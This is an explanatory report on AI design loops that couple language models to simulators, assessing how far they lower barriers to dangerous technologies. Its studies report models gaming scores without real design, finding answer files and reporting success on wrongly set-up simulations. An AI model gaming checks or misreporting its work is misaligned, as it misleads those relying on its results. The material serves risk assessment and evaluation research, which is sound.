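# AI-driven design with simulators: the risk of making dangerous technologies easier to develop, and the safeguards

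## What is a simulation feedback loop, and which barriers might it lower?

A simulator is software that predicts how a design would behave, so that engineers can test it without building it. Bridge builders and carmakers have used simulators for decades. More recently, researchers have connected them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a simulation feedback loop, the model proposes a design, the simulator scores it, and the model uses the result to make its next proposal.

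People mostly build these loops for ordinary engineering, to get lighter parts or better instruments. The worry is that the same loops could bring people without specialist training closer to developing technologies, most obviously weapons, that have stayed rare because governments keep the details secret or because few people have the skills. How justified this worry is depends partly on what a loop does and partly on what has kept those technologies rare.

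### How the loop works

A person first writes a brief that states what the design must do, the limits it must respect, and the objective, which is the score to be improved (low weight at a required strength, for example). The language model produces a design, usually as a short file of dimensions or code that draws the part. The simulator predicts how that part would behave, and a scoring program turns the prediction into a number and checks the limits. The model then uses the results to revise the design, and the cycle repeats until the design is good enough or the simulation budget runs out.

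For example, someone might want the lightest aluminium shelf bracket that can carry 30 kg. The simulator predicts the load at which the bracket bends permanently.

| Round | Proposed design | Weight | Predicted limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid triangle | 400 g | 120 kg | Strong enough, but four times stronger than the brief requires |
| 2 | Same outline, thinner, with the middle cut out | 180 g | 24 kg | Too weak; the stress peaks at the inner corner |
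| 3 | As in round 2, with the inner corner thickened and rounded | 210 g | 33 kg | Meets the brief at about half the first weight |

Between rounds 2 and 3, the score shows only that the second bracket is too weak. The full stress results show where it is weak, and a model trained on a lot of engineering text can connect a strained corner with the usual remedy. But nobody has built the resulting bracket. Its margin over the required load is 10%, and the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a design performs in a simulator and how it performs when built, could easily be larger than that.

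Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) built a working version of much the same thing in *Physics-in-the-Loop*. Given a load, the fixed supports and the available space, their system has to design a part that uses as little material as possible and has a safety factor (the material's strength divided by the highest stress in the part) between 2 and 5. Separate copies of a language model plan the part, write the code that draws it, inspect the shape and run the stress simulation. With the simulator, 49 of 83 designs (59%) fell within the target range. When the models could judge a part only by its appearance, 6 of 27 (22%) did, and most of the misses were far stronger than necessary. The second group is small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

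The method is not specific to brackets. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, defines the loop as requiring only a way to submit candidates and get grounded feedback on them. The same loop works on something else when given a different simulator and brief, which is why a technique from civil engineering raises a security question.

### Two ways a loop improves

In the bracket example the model itself never changes. It receives the brief and the record of past attempts, and each new proposal draws on a longer record. If x₁ to xₜ are the designs so far and s₁ to sₜ their scores, the next design is

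xₜ₊₁ = M(brief, x₁, s₁, …, xₜ, sₜ)

where M is the same model in every round. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026), a paper on designing energy systems, traces the idea to a method called OPRO, in which a model receives earlier solutions with their scores and writes better ones. Clear the record and the model is back where it started, though the user still has the designs.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes M itself. M produces batches of designs, the simulator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts M's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring designs become more likely. The skill stays in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them has it too. This method usually needs many more simulations. It also requires the ability to alter the weights, which anyone has with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and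 retrain).

Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, compared prompting with reinforcement learning on simplified particle detectors, using the same simulators and scores. One task was to place sensors in a calorimeter, which measures particle energy. For one class of particle, evenly spaced sensors gave an energy spread of 32.1%. The best of four language models, working only from a record of past designs, reduced it to 26.6%. A reinforcement-learning agent from an earlier study had reached 24.3%. Prompting therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, without any training for the task. The reinforcement-learning agent was not a language model, but Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, applied reinforcement learning to a language model directly in a study of model rockets.

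### What a language model adds to an ordinary optimiser

Engineers were coupling simulators to search algorithms long before language models existed. An ordinary optimiser changes some numbers, checks the score and keeps what works, but an expert has to choose which numbers it changes. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person must cut the design down to a few parameters because classical optimisers need more simulations as the number of parameters grows. One standard method has to run one more simulation than there are parameters before it can take its first step. For a part with 1,000 adjustable dimensions and a simulation that lasts an hour, those simulations take about six weeks of computing.

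A language model can skip much of this. It starts from general engineering knowledge instead of a random guess, it can use the full results as well as the score, and it can change a part's proportions instead of adjusting one dimension at a time. The advantage shrinks on small problems. Starostina and colleagues found that a good classical optimiser was competitive on a part with only four adjustable values. Some older methods are also less limited. Topology optimisation, an established technique for deciding where a part needs material, solved the same load problems as Berger and colleagues' system in similar time, but someone has to redraw its output before an engineer can edit it.

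The language model therefore takes over mainly the work of structuring the problem, and only part of that. Zoccheddu and colleagues had to write a step that repaired proposals which broke the size or budget limits. They judged that the loop would otherwise have wasted most of its simulations. Starostina and colleagues left the simulation set-up to humans because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and then reported success. That failure is especially dangerous for a beginner, because the loop returns a high score for the wrong problem and it takes an expert to notice.

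*Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) illustrates how much checking matters. A language model directly produced 30 robot designs, and the researchers could verify none as feasible. They had more success when the language model wrote an explicit engineering model, which people could inspect and correct before a conventional optimiser searched for designs.

### The barriers

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a chemistry system that improves synthesis, which may help people make both medicines and toxic substances. Simulation feedback loops and many of the simulators inside them are also dual-use. But dual use alone does not make a technology dangerous, because many harmful things that are possible in principle are very hard to do in practice,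 for several reasons.

Simonds warns about two of these barriers, classification and the need for specialised expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, records the argument that would-be makers of biological and chemical weapons still face other barriers: getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. The following list includes these barriers and one more, getting the data that engineers need to check a simulator.

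| Barrier | What it keeps out of reach | Could a loop lower it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal secrecy | Designs and results that the law forbids people to share | Yes, where public science is enough to work out the answer again |
| Specialist expertise | Knowing what to try, and how to improve it | Yes, most directly |
| Tacit knowledge | Skill gained by practice that is hard to write down or pass on in text | Barely, though the language model may help with advice |
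| Test data | Measurements from real trials | No; the loop depends on them |
| Materials | Scarce or regulated substances and components | No |
| Manufacturing | The equipment and ability to make the design as drawn | No |

Tacit knowledge is the contested barrier. A simulator scores designs but doesn't teach anyone the hands-on skill needed to make them. The language model in the loop can also answer questions, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and dispute that tacit knowledge was ever much of a barrier. They cite, among other evidence, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows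 that someone can overcome the barrier, but not how often it has stopped others, because people who give up rarely leave a record.

Test data deserve more attention than they get. The rocket simulator that Simonds used had been compared with real flights, which is a large part of the reason to trust its scores. In a field where trials are secret or illegal, an outsider may have a simulator but no way to know whether it is accurate.

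The barriers also combine. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others mainly on physical work or tacit knowledge. Its model of cyberattacks multiplies the chances of getting through each stage, since an attacker has to pass them all. The same arithmetic works for building a device. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 10% chance of arriving at a sound design and then a 1% chance of building it. The overall chance is 0.1%. If a loop raises the first figure to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8%, which is eight times higher but still below 1%. Readers who disagree about how alarming that result is usually disagree about the chance of building the device.

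### Uplift, and for whom

A loop could lower a barrier but make little difference to a person who would have overcome it anyway. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other resources available to them.

Organisations use the word in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes in a model's own performance between versions. The baseline varies too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives internet access without AI as an example. The choice of baseline matters a good deal for simulation loops,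 because a loop looks much more impressive when compared with a beginner using a search engine than with an engineer who already runs an optimiser.

Who gets the help also matters. Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, and some treat novices and experts separately. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", create known threats. It can reach the "Critical" threshold by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic similarly distinguishes people with basic technical backgrounds from expert-backed teams, as Anterola and colleagues set out. Google DeepMind instead has a single threshold, for actors with low to medium resources.

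Helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt something already known, while helping expert teams affects far fewer people but may let them get further or reach something new. Researchers still disagree about which group gains more from AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In simulation loops, the need for a sound set-up favours the expert team, which has someone who can write one and may also have the workshop and the test data. A novice would gain most from a model that also wrote the set-up correctly.

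## Where does the warning come from, and does its experiment support it?

The warning comes from *LLMs for Engineering*, Toby Simonds's April 2025 paper on model rockets. Two short paragraphs near its end deal with safety. Simonds writes there that language models improved by reinforcement learning "could significantly lower barriers to developing dangerous technologies", and makes three claims about policy:

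- Rapid optimisation against a simulator may democratise knowledge that classification and scarce expertise used to protect.
- Rules that limit training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, look increasingly ineffective.
- Methods that people apply while a model is running, instead of during its training, can bypass conventional safeguards.

Simonds names no dangerous technology and does not describe how anyone would turn a simulated design into a weapon, so any support for the claims must come from the rocket results.

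### The rocket experiment

Simonds's benchmark, RocketBench, connects language models to RocketPy, a public flight simulator. Its two tasks, taken from student rocketry competitions, are to reach a set altitude and to land close to a target. The designer chooses a commercial motor and materials from a fixed list and fills in the dimensions on a template. The simulator models the flight, and a scoring program marks it out of 100 based on accuracy, cost, structural damage and landing speed.

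One experienced human had ten attempts at this, and so did a set of general-purpose models that worked from prompts alone. Simonds also used reinforcement learning on the simulator's scores to retrain Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time.

| Designer | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced human, best attempt | 76.57 | 91.6 |
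| Best prompted model | about 75.7 | 71.78 |
| Retrained small model, best design | 79.98 | 95.6 |

The prompted models' first designs for the altitude task were comparable to the human's, but the models made poor use of the simulation results and stopped improving. On the landing task, the best of them, OpenAI's o1, finished almost 20 points behind the human. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date.

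The small model started much lower, with its average design scoring the equivalent of 19 points on the altitude task and 2 on the landing task. Its average rose to 76 on the altitude task after 50 rounds of training and to 94 on the landing task after 84. Its best landing design came down within 12 metres of the target. Simonds estimates that the model needed about 3,000 simulations to overtake the human.

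The strongest evidence for the warning is how much Qwen 2.5 7B, a model anyone can download, improved with training. It was close to useless at the landing task beforehand, but after a few thousand runs of a free simulator it outperformed much larger models and someone who knew the subject. If the same were true in a dangerous field, neither a model's size nor its initial ability would be a good guide to what somebody could do with it.

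### How much the win over the human proves

Simonds writes in the abstract that the small model outperforms "human experts", but acknowledges in the limitations section that there was only one expert. That person had ten attempts, while the retrained model had around 300 times as many.

The best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few, even when the designers are equally skilled. If two designers' scores followed the same bell curve, the best of ten designs would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 3,000 about 3.5. The human and the model both learn as they go, so their attempts are not independent, as this calculation assumes, but the advantage of making more attempts is large.

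The average scores help separate skill from the benefit of extra attempts. On the landing task, the small model's average design at the end of training (94) beat the human's best (91.6), so a few lucky designs cannot explain the result. On the altitude task, the model's average (76) was about level with the human's best (76.57), and its lead of 3.4 points may be due in large part to the number of attempts. Simonds also found that small changes to a design sometimes had disproportionately large effects on the flight, which is another reason not to rely on a single peak score. We don't know what the human would have scored on either task after 3,000 simulations, or even after 100.

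More seriously, Simonds did not run a conventional optimiser on the same tasks. The template has a few dozen settings at most, and the small model used thousands of simulations. Starostina and colleagues found that a good classical optimiser can keep up under those conditions. Simonds had also already structured the problem, which is where a language model helps most. An ordinary optimiser might therefore have matched the small model, and the experiment would then be evidence about fast simulators more than about AI. This is far from certain, because *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds of method the same number of evaluations and found that newer language-model agents beat the best numerical optimisers in four of five fields.

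Simonds also supplied a lot of the expertise by giving the model a working link to the simulator, a list of suitable parts, checks that rejected impossible designs, and a score that already defined a good rocket. Simonds names the simulator link and the score as the main bottlenecks to using the method more widely. Zoccheddu and colleagues make much the same point about particle detectors, where people still have to decide what the training algorithm may change, which constraints apply and what it should reward.

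It is easy to mistake a high score for good design. In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) trained a small model to design instruments that guide beams of neutrons. An early training run raised its success rate from 18% to 98.7%. They then wrote a simple rule that copied two limits from the task description into the design, and it passed 96.3% of the time. In all, they found nine ways to score without designing anything, all in a reward and a set of tasks that they had written themselves. Simonds ran no comparable check. The rocket score covers several qualities, so a shortcut that crude seems unlikely, but it is hard to say how much of the 95.6 reflects good engineering rather than a good fit to one scoring program.

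### Did other groups get the same result?

No one seems to have published a rerun of the two rocket tasks. Several groups have since trained small language models against other simulators. Training helped in each case, but the small model did not always outperform the large ones.

After discarding the flawed task, Ding and Do ran what is probably the best-controlled version of the experiment. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to set the dimensions of a neutron guide and tested it on 300 new problems, all with conditions outside its training range. In *SciDesignBench*, van Dijk and Vrkic (2026) trained a model of the same size on three drug-design problems.

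| Study | Task | Small model before reinforcement learning | After | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Do | Neutron guide | 11% | 77% | 98–99% |
| van Dijk and Vrkic | Adjusting a drug candidate's properties | 30% | 41% | 40% |
| van Dijk and Vrkic | Setting a drug's dosing schedule | 24% | 36% | 48% |
| van Dijk and Vrkic | Fitting a molecule to a protein | 42% | 59% | Above 59% |

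The percentages are success rates. The small model does better in only one of the four rows, by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) report a result closer to Simonds's in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to write programs that solve the equations of heat, waves and fluids. On the kinds of equation in the training set, these small models matched or beat much larger ones when every model had to write its program in one go. But before any reinforcement learning, the team taught the small models from a bank of working solvers covering 71 standard numerical methods, so they did not learn from the simulator alone. The bank contains a lot of expert knowledge, and a novice in a secretive field would have trouble assembling the equivalent.

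In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models build vehicles and catapults in a computer game with simulated physics. Reinforcement learning improved the best machine the model found even when the number of designs was fixed, so the gain does not come only from having more designs to choose from.

Ding and Do also ran the comparison with ordinary search that is missing from the rocket paper. The trained model solved 77% of the problems. With the same number of simulations per problem, the best of three classical optimisers solved 13%. It solved 74% with three times as many simulations, and 81% with the original number when the researchers first gave it the relevant physics formula. Training the model therefore helped about as much as tripling the simulations on each new problem, or supplying one piece of physics that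 an expert could have provided. This is a useful gain, but much smaller than the phrase "outperforms human experts" suggests. Results also varied between training runs. A second run of the neutron-guide training reached 69%, and in a related experiment that trained one model on three tasks together, changing only the random seed cut the success rate on one task from 55% to 2%.

These studies make the training effect credible but cast doubt on the ranking of Simonds's small model above the large ones. The small model won partly because the large models of 2025 were bad at using feedback, and newer design agents are much better at it. In van Dijk and Vrkic's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of design problems in one attempt and 76% after up to 20 rounds with the simulator. GPT-4o, which Simonds also tested, reached 53% after five rounds and only 55% after 20.

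The way researchers connect a model to a simulator also affects how well the model performs. Chen and colleagues found that the same model scored 30% higher on average when it could write code and analyse past results before each proposal than when it had to reply with a design immediately. Some of the plateau in the rocket experiment may therefore have come from how the model was connected to the simulator.

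This both strengthens and weakens the warning. Someone with bad intentions may no longer need to retrain a model, which removes a technical hurdle. But the strongest prompted models mostly run on their developers' servers, where the developer can refuse a request, a safeguard that doesn't exist when someone has their own retrained open-weight model.

### From the simulator to the launch site

Nobody built or flew any of Simonds's designs. The closest thing to a direct reply is *RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that did fly its rockets. The group concluded from Simonds's results that a language model should not work out numerical corrections by itself. In their system, the model coordinates dedicated tools that calculate stability, simulate the flight and estimate the weight of each part.

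The group launched four rockets in May 2026, and all four took off stably. One broke up when the charge that releases its parachute fired late, another never released its parachute and hit the ground at high speed, and the other two came back fit to fly again. Only two of the four carried altimeters, and those two reached 80% and 84% of the predicted height. The rocket that performed best also had the most human involvement in its development. People also repaired cracks in the printed parts, inspected the rockets before launch and held the certificates needed to buy motors of this class.

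These were different rockets, and a different simulator had predicted their heights, so the shortfall cannot simply be subtracted from Simonds's scores. But it does show that a lead of three or four points is small compared with the error a simulator can make. The ranking of human and model would stay the same if the simulator overestimated every rocket by the same proportion, but it may not hold if the model has found designs that exploit the simulator's particular errors. A model that makes thousands of attempts has far more chances to find such errors than a person who makes ten.

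### What this means for the three policy claims

Simonds's experiment did not directly test any of the three claims. It comes closest on training compute.

To democratise restricted knowledge, a loop would have to work for people without the relevant training and produce designs containing something the public cannot already look up. No beginner used RocketBench, so the experiment does not measure how much a loop would help one. Its subject was also open, with handbooks, clubs and parts catalogues, and involved no classified knowledge. Simonds attributes the small number of simulations partly to the physics and engineering in language models' training text. That text would cover a secret field less thoroughly, so the models would have a smaller head start. How much smaller is hard to guess, because general physics would still apply and the small model learned the landing task from a start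 near zero. The claim about classification therefore remains a conjecture, though a public experiment could hardly have used classified designs to test it. The claim about expertise has somewhat more support, but the loop replaced only the expert who adjusts the design and still needed the one who sets up the problem.

The evidence lends some support to Simonds's doubts about limits on training compute. A model far smaller than the leading ones beat them at a specific job after a modest amount of extra training. Ding and Do's training run took about three and a half hours on a single data-centre chip, which suggests how little compute the extra training can require. A rule that covered only very large training runs would miss it. However, Simonds did not measure the compute involved or compare it with any legal limit, and creating the original Qwen model had already taken far more. Simonds's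 stated reason for doubting compute limits is also that models gain worrying abilities from techniques applied while they run, but the result that would support the doubt came from training.

That mismatch matters most for the claim about bypassing safeguards. In the rocket experiment, the methods applied at run time were the weaker ones, and prompted models with repeated feedback stayed below the human on both tasks. The experiment also had no safeguards to bypass, because designing a rocket for a student competition is a permitted request, so there was no reason for a model to refuse it, and Simonds did not test any filter or monitoring system.

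The claim is easier to defend if "safeguards" includes the tests that developers and regulators use to judge how capable a model is. Simonds's own data support that reading poorly, but later data support it better. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 24% to 76% over 20 rounds without retraining, and an evaluation that allowed it one attempt without a simulator would have missed most of what it could do.

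## How much engineering expertise do these loops replace today?

In the rocket experiment, Simonds did much of the engineer's work before the model made its first proposal. Civilian studies from 2026 use stronger models and harder problems, and most describe in detail what people did beforehand, so we can tell which jobs the loop took over and which jobs people still did.

### A stent in fifteen simulations

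The most striking result comes from a November 2026 study in which Starostina and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent. A stent is a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A balloon expands it inside the vessel, and most of the strain occurs in the bends of the struts, called crowns. Magnesium gradually dissolves in the body, but it stretches less before failing than the alloys in permanent stents, so lowering the strain in the crowns makes damage less likely.

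The model could change about 1,650 values in the stent's computer-aided design (CAD), from the width of the struts to small bumps on the edges of each of the 60 crowns. The objective was the 90th percentile of the crown strains, which only the six most strained crowns exceed. The new stent also had to open as wide as the original, shorten no more as it expanded and use no more metal. The limit was fifteen simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design.

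In each round the model analysed the full simulation results with its own code and submitted up to three designs, with a prediction for each. Ordinary software then built, simulated and scored them. Nobody intervened during the session. One of the first three designs lowered the objective by 24%, though it shortened slightly more than the limit allowed. The thirteenth lowered it by 32% while meeting all the limits. Rebuilding the same design rarely changes the score by more than 2.5%, so noise cannot explain the gain. The model calls cost US$19.44 and the run took 35 hours.

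The US$19 figure excludes computing, simulation software licences and the researchers' time. The figure of 1,650 values overstates the size of the search, because the model usually gave whole families of crowns the same shape, and most of its designs would take only 27 to 40 values to write down. But the model found this simplification on its own, which is normally an expert's job.

The 32% also comes from a simplified simulation, which leaves out the step where the stent is squeezed onto the balloon. A colleague ran an earlier design through a much more detailed simulation, where it was 14% better than the original, compared with 25% in the simplified one. Its most damaged spot had 63% less damage, but slightly more of the metal exceeded the damage threshold, and squeezing the stent onto the balloon took about 16% more force. Nobody made the stent. The starting point was an openly published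 research design, so we don't know whether the model could improve a good commercial one.

### Was the model using the results?

GPT-6 Astra was presumably trained on a lot of text about stents, so it might have made sensible changes without using the simulation results. To check this, Starostina and colleagues replayed the run up to a chosen round and let the model continue from there four times, twice with the real results and twice with the same numbers shuffled between crowns of the same kind. The shuffled results looked plausible but put the highest strains in the wrong places.

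With every design, the model had to predict which three crowns would be most strained. In the continuations that began after the first round, it made 18 of these predictions from the real results and 18 from the shuffled ones.

| Results the model received | Predictions among the five crowns that these results showed as most strained | Predictions among the five crowns that really were most strained |
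|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Shuffled | 14 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

The researchers repeated the test just before the best design, when the model was correcting individual crowns. The model aimed its changes at the most strained crowns in both continuations with the real results and in neither with the shuffled results. It was clearly using the feedback, at least for these fine corrections. However, its main reinforcement did not follow the shuffled numbers, and two continuations of each kind are too few for statistics.

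Prior knowledge seems to have mattered most at the start. In an earlier session, the model saw only the original design's results and proposed a change that lowered the objective by 7.5%. The researchers then gave it the same numbers with neutral names and no mention of stents or physics. It reacted to a quirk in how the simulation holds the stent in place, and its change did not improve the objective and made the stent shorten 66% more. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single call with no chance to revise, but it suggests that a model can misread numbers when it doesn't know what they describe. A model working in a field with little public literature would be closer to that situation.

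### How ordinary optimisers compared

Starostina and colleagues also ran Tosca and Bayesian optimisation on three problems, with similar simulation budgets. Tosca is a commercial program that improves a part by moving its surface in small steps. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method that builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose the next design. The table shows the improvement over the starting design.

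| Problem | Adjustable values | Language models | Tosca | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | About 1,650 | 26% and 32% (two runs) | 10% | Not run |
| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | 27–47% (12 runs) | 36% | 27%, changing two values |
| Single crown | 4 | 10–22% (nine complete sessions) | Not run | 9–15% (five runs) |

On the stent, Tosca gained its 10% by the third simulation and then stopped improving. It did much better when it started from a redesign that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single call, ending 20% below the original. The model was good at changing the stent's proportions and Tosca at refining the result. The researchers ran Tosca with its standard settings and accept that an expert might well have succeeded with a different set-up. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of what a beginner would gain from a language model than of what a Tosca specialist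 would.

The plate is an example bundled with Tosca, so the program should perform at its best on it. The language models still beat it in 9 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 won all six of their runs between them. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, won three of their six, and that gap is too small to be reassuring.

Bayesian optimisation caught up with the language models when there were only four values to adjust. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro met the standard the researchers had set beforehand, which was to beat the optimiser's median result in at least two of three sessions. The language models' best designs were still better, and their lead grew (19% for the best model, 5% for the best optimiser run) when the researchers removed the small tolerance they had allowed on each limit. On small problems, somebody who can run a standard optimiser therefore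 gains less from a language model, and less reliably.

### High scores without skill

All these comparisons assume that a good score means a good design. After a simple copying rule had nearly matched their trained model in NeutronGym, Ding and Do wrote a set of checks that every new type of task had to pass before they would read anything into a model's score. None of the checks uses a language model:

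- They look for the best single answer and submit it to every problem. The task fails if this could plausibly solve more than 20% of them.
- They write simple rules that copy numbers from the task description. The task fails if such a rule works.
- They try each problem's solution on all the other problems, to see whether answers are interchangeable.

Four of their task designs failed. In one, they measured improvement from a deliberately poor starting design, and untrained models passed 80–93% of the problems. In the tasks they kept, the model is given the beam that a hidden design produces and has to match it, so there is nothing useful to copy. In the main task, no single answer solves more than 4% of the problems, and a textbook optics formula solves 28%.

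The checks still missed a flaw in a task about curved neutron guides, where about a quarter of the problems accepted almost any guide that let enough neutrons through. Ding and Do noticed only when they counted the different designs the model had used and found 42 in 141 passes, with one design appearing 17 times. In the main task, 225 of 230 passing designs were different. They read these counts by hand and say they have no general test for this kind of shortcut.

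A model can also pass without engineering skill by remembering a published design. Many published neutron instruments come with the simulator as example files, and in a pilot, models found the answer file in 4 of 7 attempts using permitted tools. Ding and Do then blocked access to these files and tested what each model could write from memory. The best of seven models passed 7 of 16 tasks, including rebuilding 5 of 12 published instruments from their specifications. No model met a target for improving an instrument. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and would probably do better.

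Starostina and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They had to limit the stent's shortening in millimetres, because a model can meet a percentage limit by making the whole stent longer. It takes some knowledge of stents to see why this defeats the purpose of the limit. A beginner who wrote the limit as a percentage would have received a worse stent that scored better.

### Lenses and light

*HALO* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a wider range of tasks, with 52 problems in nanophotonics, the design of structures small enough to control light at the scale of its wavelength. Some problems came from the laboratory's earlier projects, some came from published papers, and some were more open-ended. Each model had five rounds and one hour per problem.

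The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing its own simulation code, which succeeded on 90% of the laboratory problems, 86% of those from papers and 64% of the open ones, for an average of 80%. With a fixed procedure and a ready-made link to the simulator, the same model averaged 69%. Weaker models often did better with the fixed procedure. Across all five models, agents that wrote their own code failed in 115 attempts. Fifty of these ended in coding errors or misplaced files, 33 ran out of time, and only six failed mainly because the design missed its target. Better programming would fix many of these failures, and language models have been improving quickly at programming.

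The success rates are probably somewhat too high. The model that designed the device also wrote the script that scored it, so both could contain the same misunderstanding of the brief. Optics experts reviewed the written explanations of the results, but this is a weaker safeguard than a scoring program that someone else wrote in advance. The models may also have seen some of the published papers in training.

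In *LENSDESIGNER* (2026), a language model designs camera-style lenses, starting from the closest match in a library of 180,000 existing designs. The paper presents this as a way to design lenses without specialist knowledge. But building the library took about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and the underlying method needed months of manual tuning. The researchers also wrote the design procedure that the model follows, and commercial software makes the final check on whether a lens works. The user may need less expertise, but only because the builders put so much of their own into the system.

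### What people supplied

The four civilian systems divide the work in similar ways.

| | Starostina and colleagues | Ding and Do | Zhang and colleagues | *LENSDESIGNER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Commercial software, plus a stent model and material data | Public neutron simulator | Existing software for simulating light | Commercial lens software, plus a faster in-house simulator |
| Interface | Code that turns named values into a stent and results into tables | 22 tools that reject invalid input | A structured design format; some agents wrote their own code instead | Lens-editing tools, a design library and a fixed procedure |
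| Objective | Crown strain, with limits on size, shortening and metal | Beam targets from hidden designs | A written brief for each problem | A specification and a sharpness threshold for each lens |
| Checks | Geometry rules, and tolerances fixed in advance | Tests for shortcuts and memorised answers | Format checks; the model wrote the marking script | Physical limits on each change |
| Judgement of results | A more detailed simulation and comparisons with other optimisers | Repeat simulations and comparisons with other optimisers | Optics experts reviewed the explanations | The commercial software's measurements against the threshold |

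Building the interface takes considerable work. During the early stent sessions, GPT-6 Astra listed changes that it could not make with the existing geometry code, and the researchers extended the code to allow them. Every new kind of part needs its own version of that code.

Setting up the simulation is the job most likely to pass to the model next. Starostina and colleagues tested this separately by describing a simple problem in plain words and leaving the model to write the simulation, the objective and the limits. The problem was to shape a metal bar so that it strains as little as possible when pulled, and the best answer is known. Five of the six models set it up correctly in 10 of their 11 sessions and found the best bar in nine of those. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, set it up correctly in one of nine sessions. In five others its simulation never ran, partly because error messages did not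 reach the model properly at first. In the remaining three it simulated the wrong thing, in one case a bar with no pulling force on it, and reported success.

The bar is an easy problem, though, and the researchers did not test whether the stronger models could also have set up the stent.

### A design assistant that outsiders cannot use

The civilian studies rely mostly on software that people can download or buy. The Multi-Agent Design Assistant is a useful contrast. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) leads its development with Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, and staff use it to design targets for fusion experiments. The US National Nuclear Security Administration pays for the work. Access to its main ingredients varies a great deal:

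- **The language model.** The team started with an open-source model and trained it further on internal documentation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*. Outsiders can get an open-source model but not the internal documentation.
- **The simulation code.** The three laboratories develop their own codes for this kind of work. LLNL reports that about 80% of this one's more than 4 million lines came from open-source libraries. That doesn't make the finished code public or easy to reproduce. The project's leader estimates that such a code takes around eight years to get up and running.
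- **The computers.** The assistant runs on two of the laboratory's supercomputers, El Capitan and Tuolumne, as LLNL (2026) describes. El Capitan belongs to the classified computing environment and Tuolumne to the unclassified one. LLNL's *New Account Setup* explains that the laboratory's top machines require particular qualifications, such as a security clearance or an affiliation.

The laboratories' experts therefore supplied the simulator and the material that taught the model to use it, and their own designers give the assistant its tasks. The starting language model is the easiest part for anyone else to obtain, but someone who had only that model would lack nearly everything that makes the system useful.

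Access can change, however. LLNL used to limit ALE3D, a different simulation code, to US citizens working on relevant government projects. The code now also has an industry version for a wider group of research partners. Whether outsiders can use a code like this depends on decisions by the laboratory and the government as well as on technical difficulty.

### How far could a non-specialist have got?

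Unlike some tests on weapons-related tasks, none of these studies had beginners use the loop, so the only evidence of how much expertise it replaces is what the experts did and when.

A non-specialist given the finished stent loop could probably have started it and received much the same design, because the experts did their work before and after the session and the model chose the best design itself. The same is true of NeutronGym, whose tasks, tools and trained models are public. This matters for security because publishing a finished loop lets users benefit from some of its builders' expertise without understanding it. The benefit is limited to problems close to the one the loop was built for, so the stent code would not help much with designing a bridge.

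Starting from nothing is much harder. The metal bar and nanophotonics results suggest that a non-specialist with a strong 2026 model could probably get a loop working for a simple part and a well-documented simulator. But the researchers knew what a correct answer looked like in the first case and had experts reviewing the results in the second, and a beginner would have neither advantage.

I doubt that a non-specialist could have produced the stent result alone. They would have needed to write the geometry code, choose a sensible measure of strain, notice the problem with percentage limits and find a better simulation to check the winning design. A strong model could help with each of these tasks, and perhaps do some of them, but the person would still have to know which answers to distrust. The loops now do most of the repeated work of improving a design once the problem is well defined.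 They do less of the work of defining the problem and judging the answer, which a beginner is least able to do.

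## Have people used AI and simulation in weapons work?

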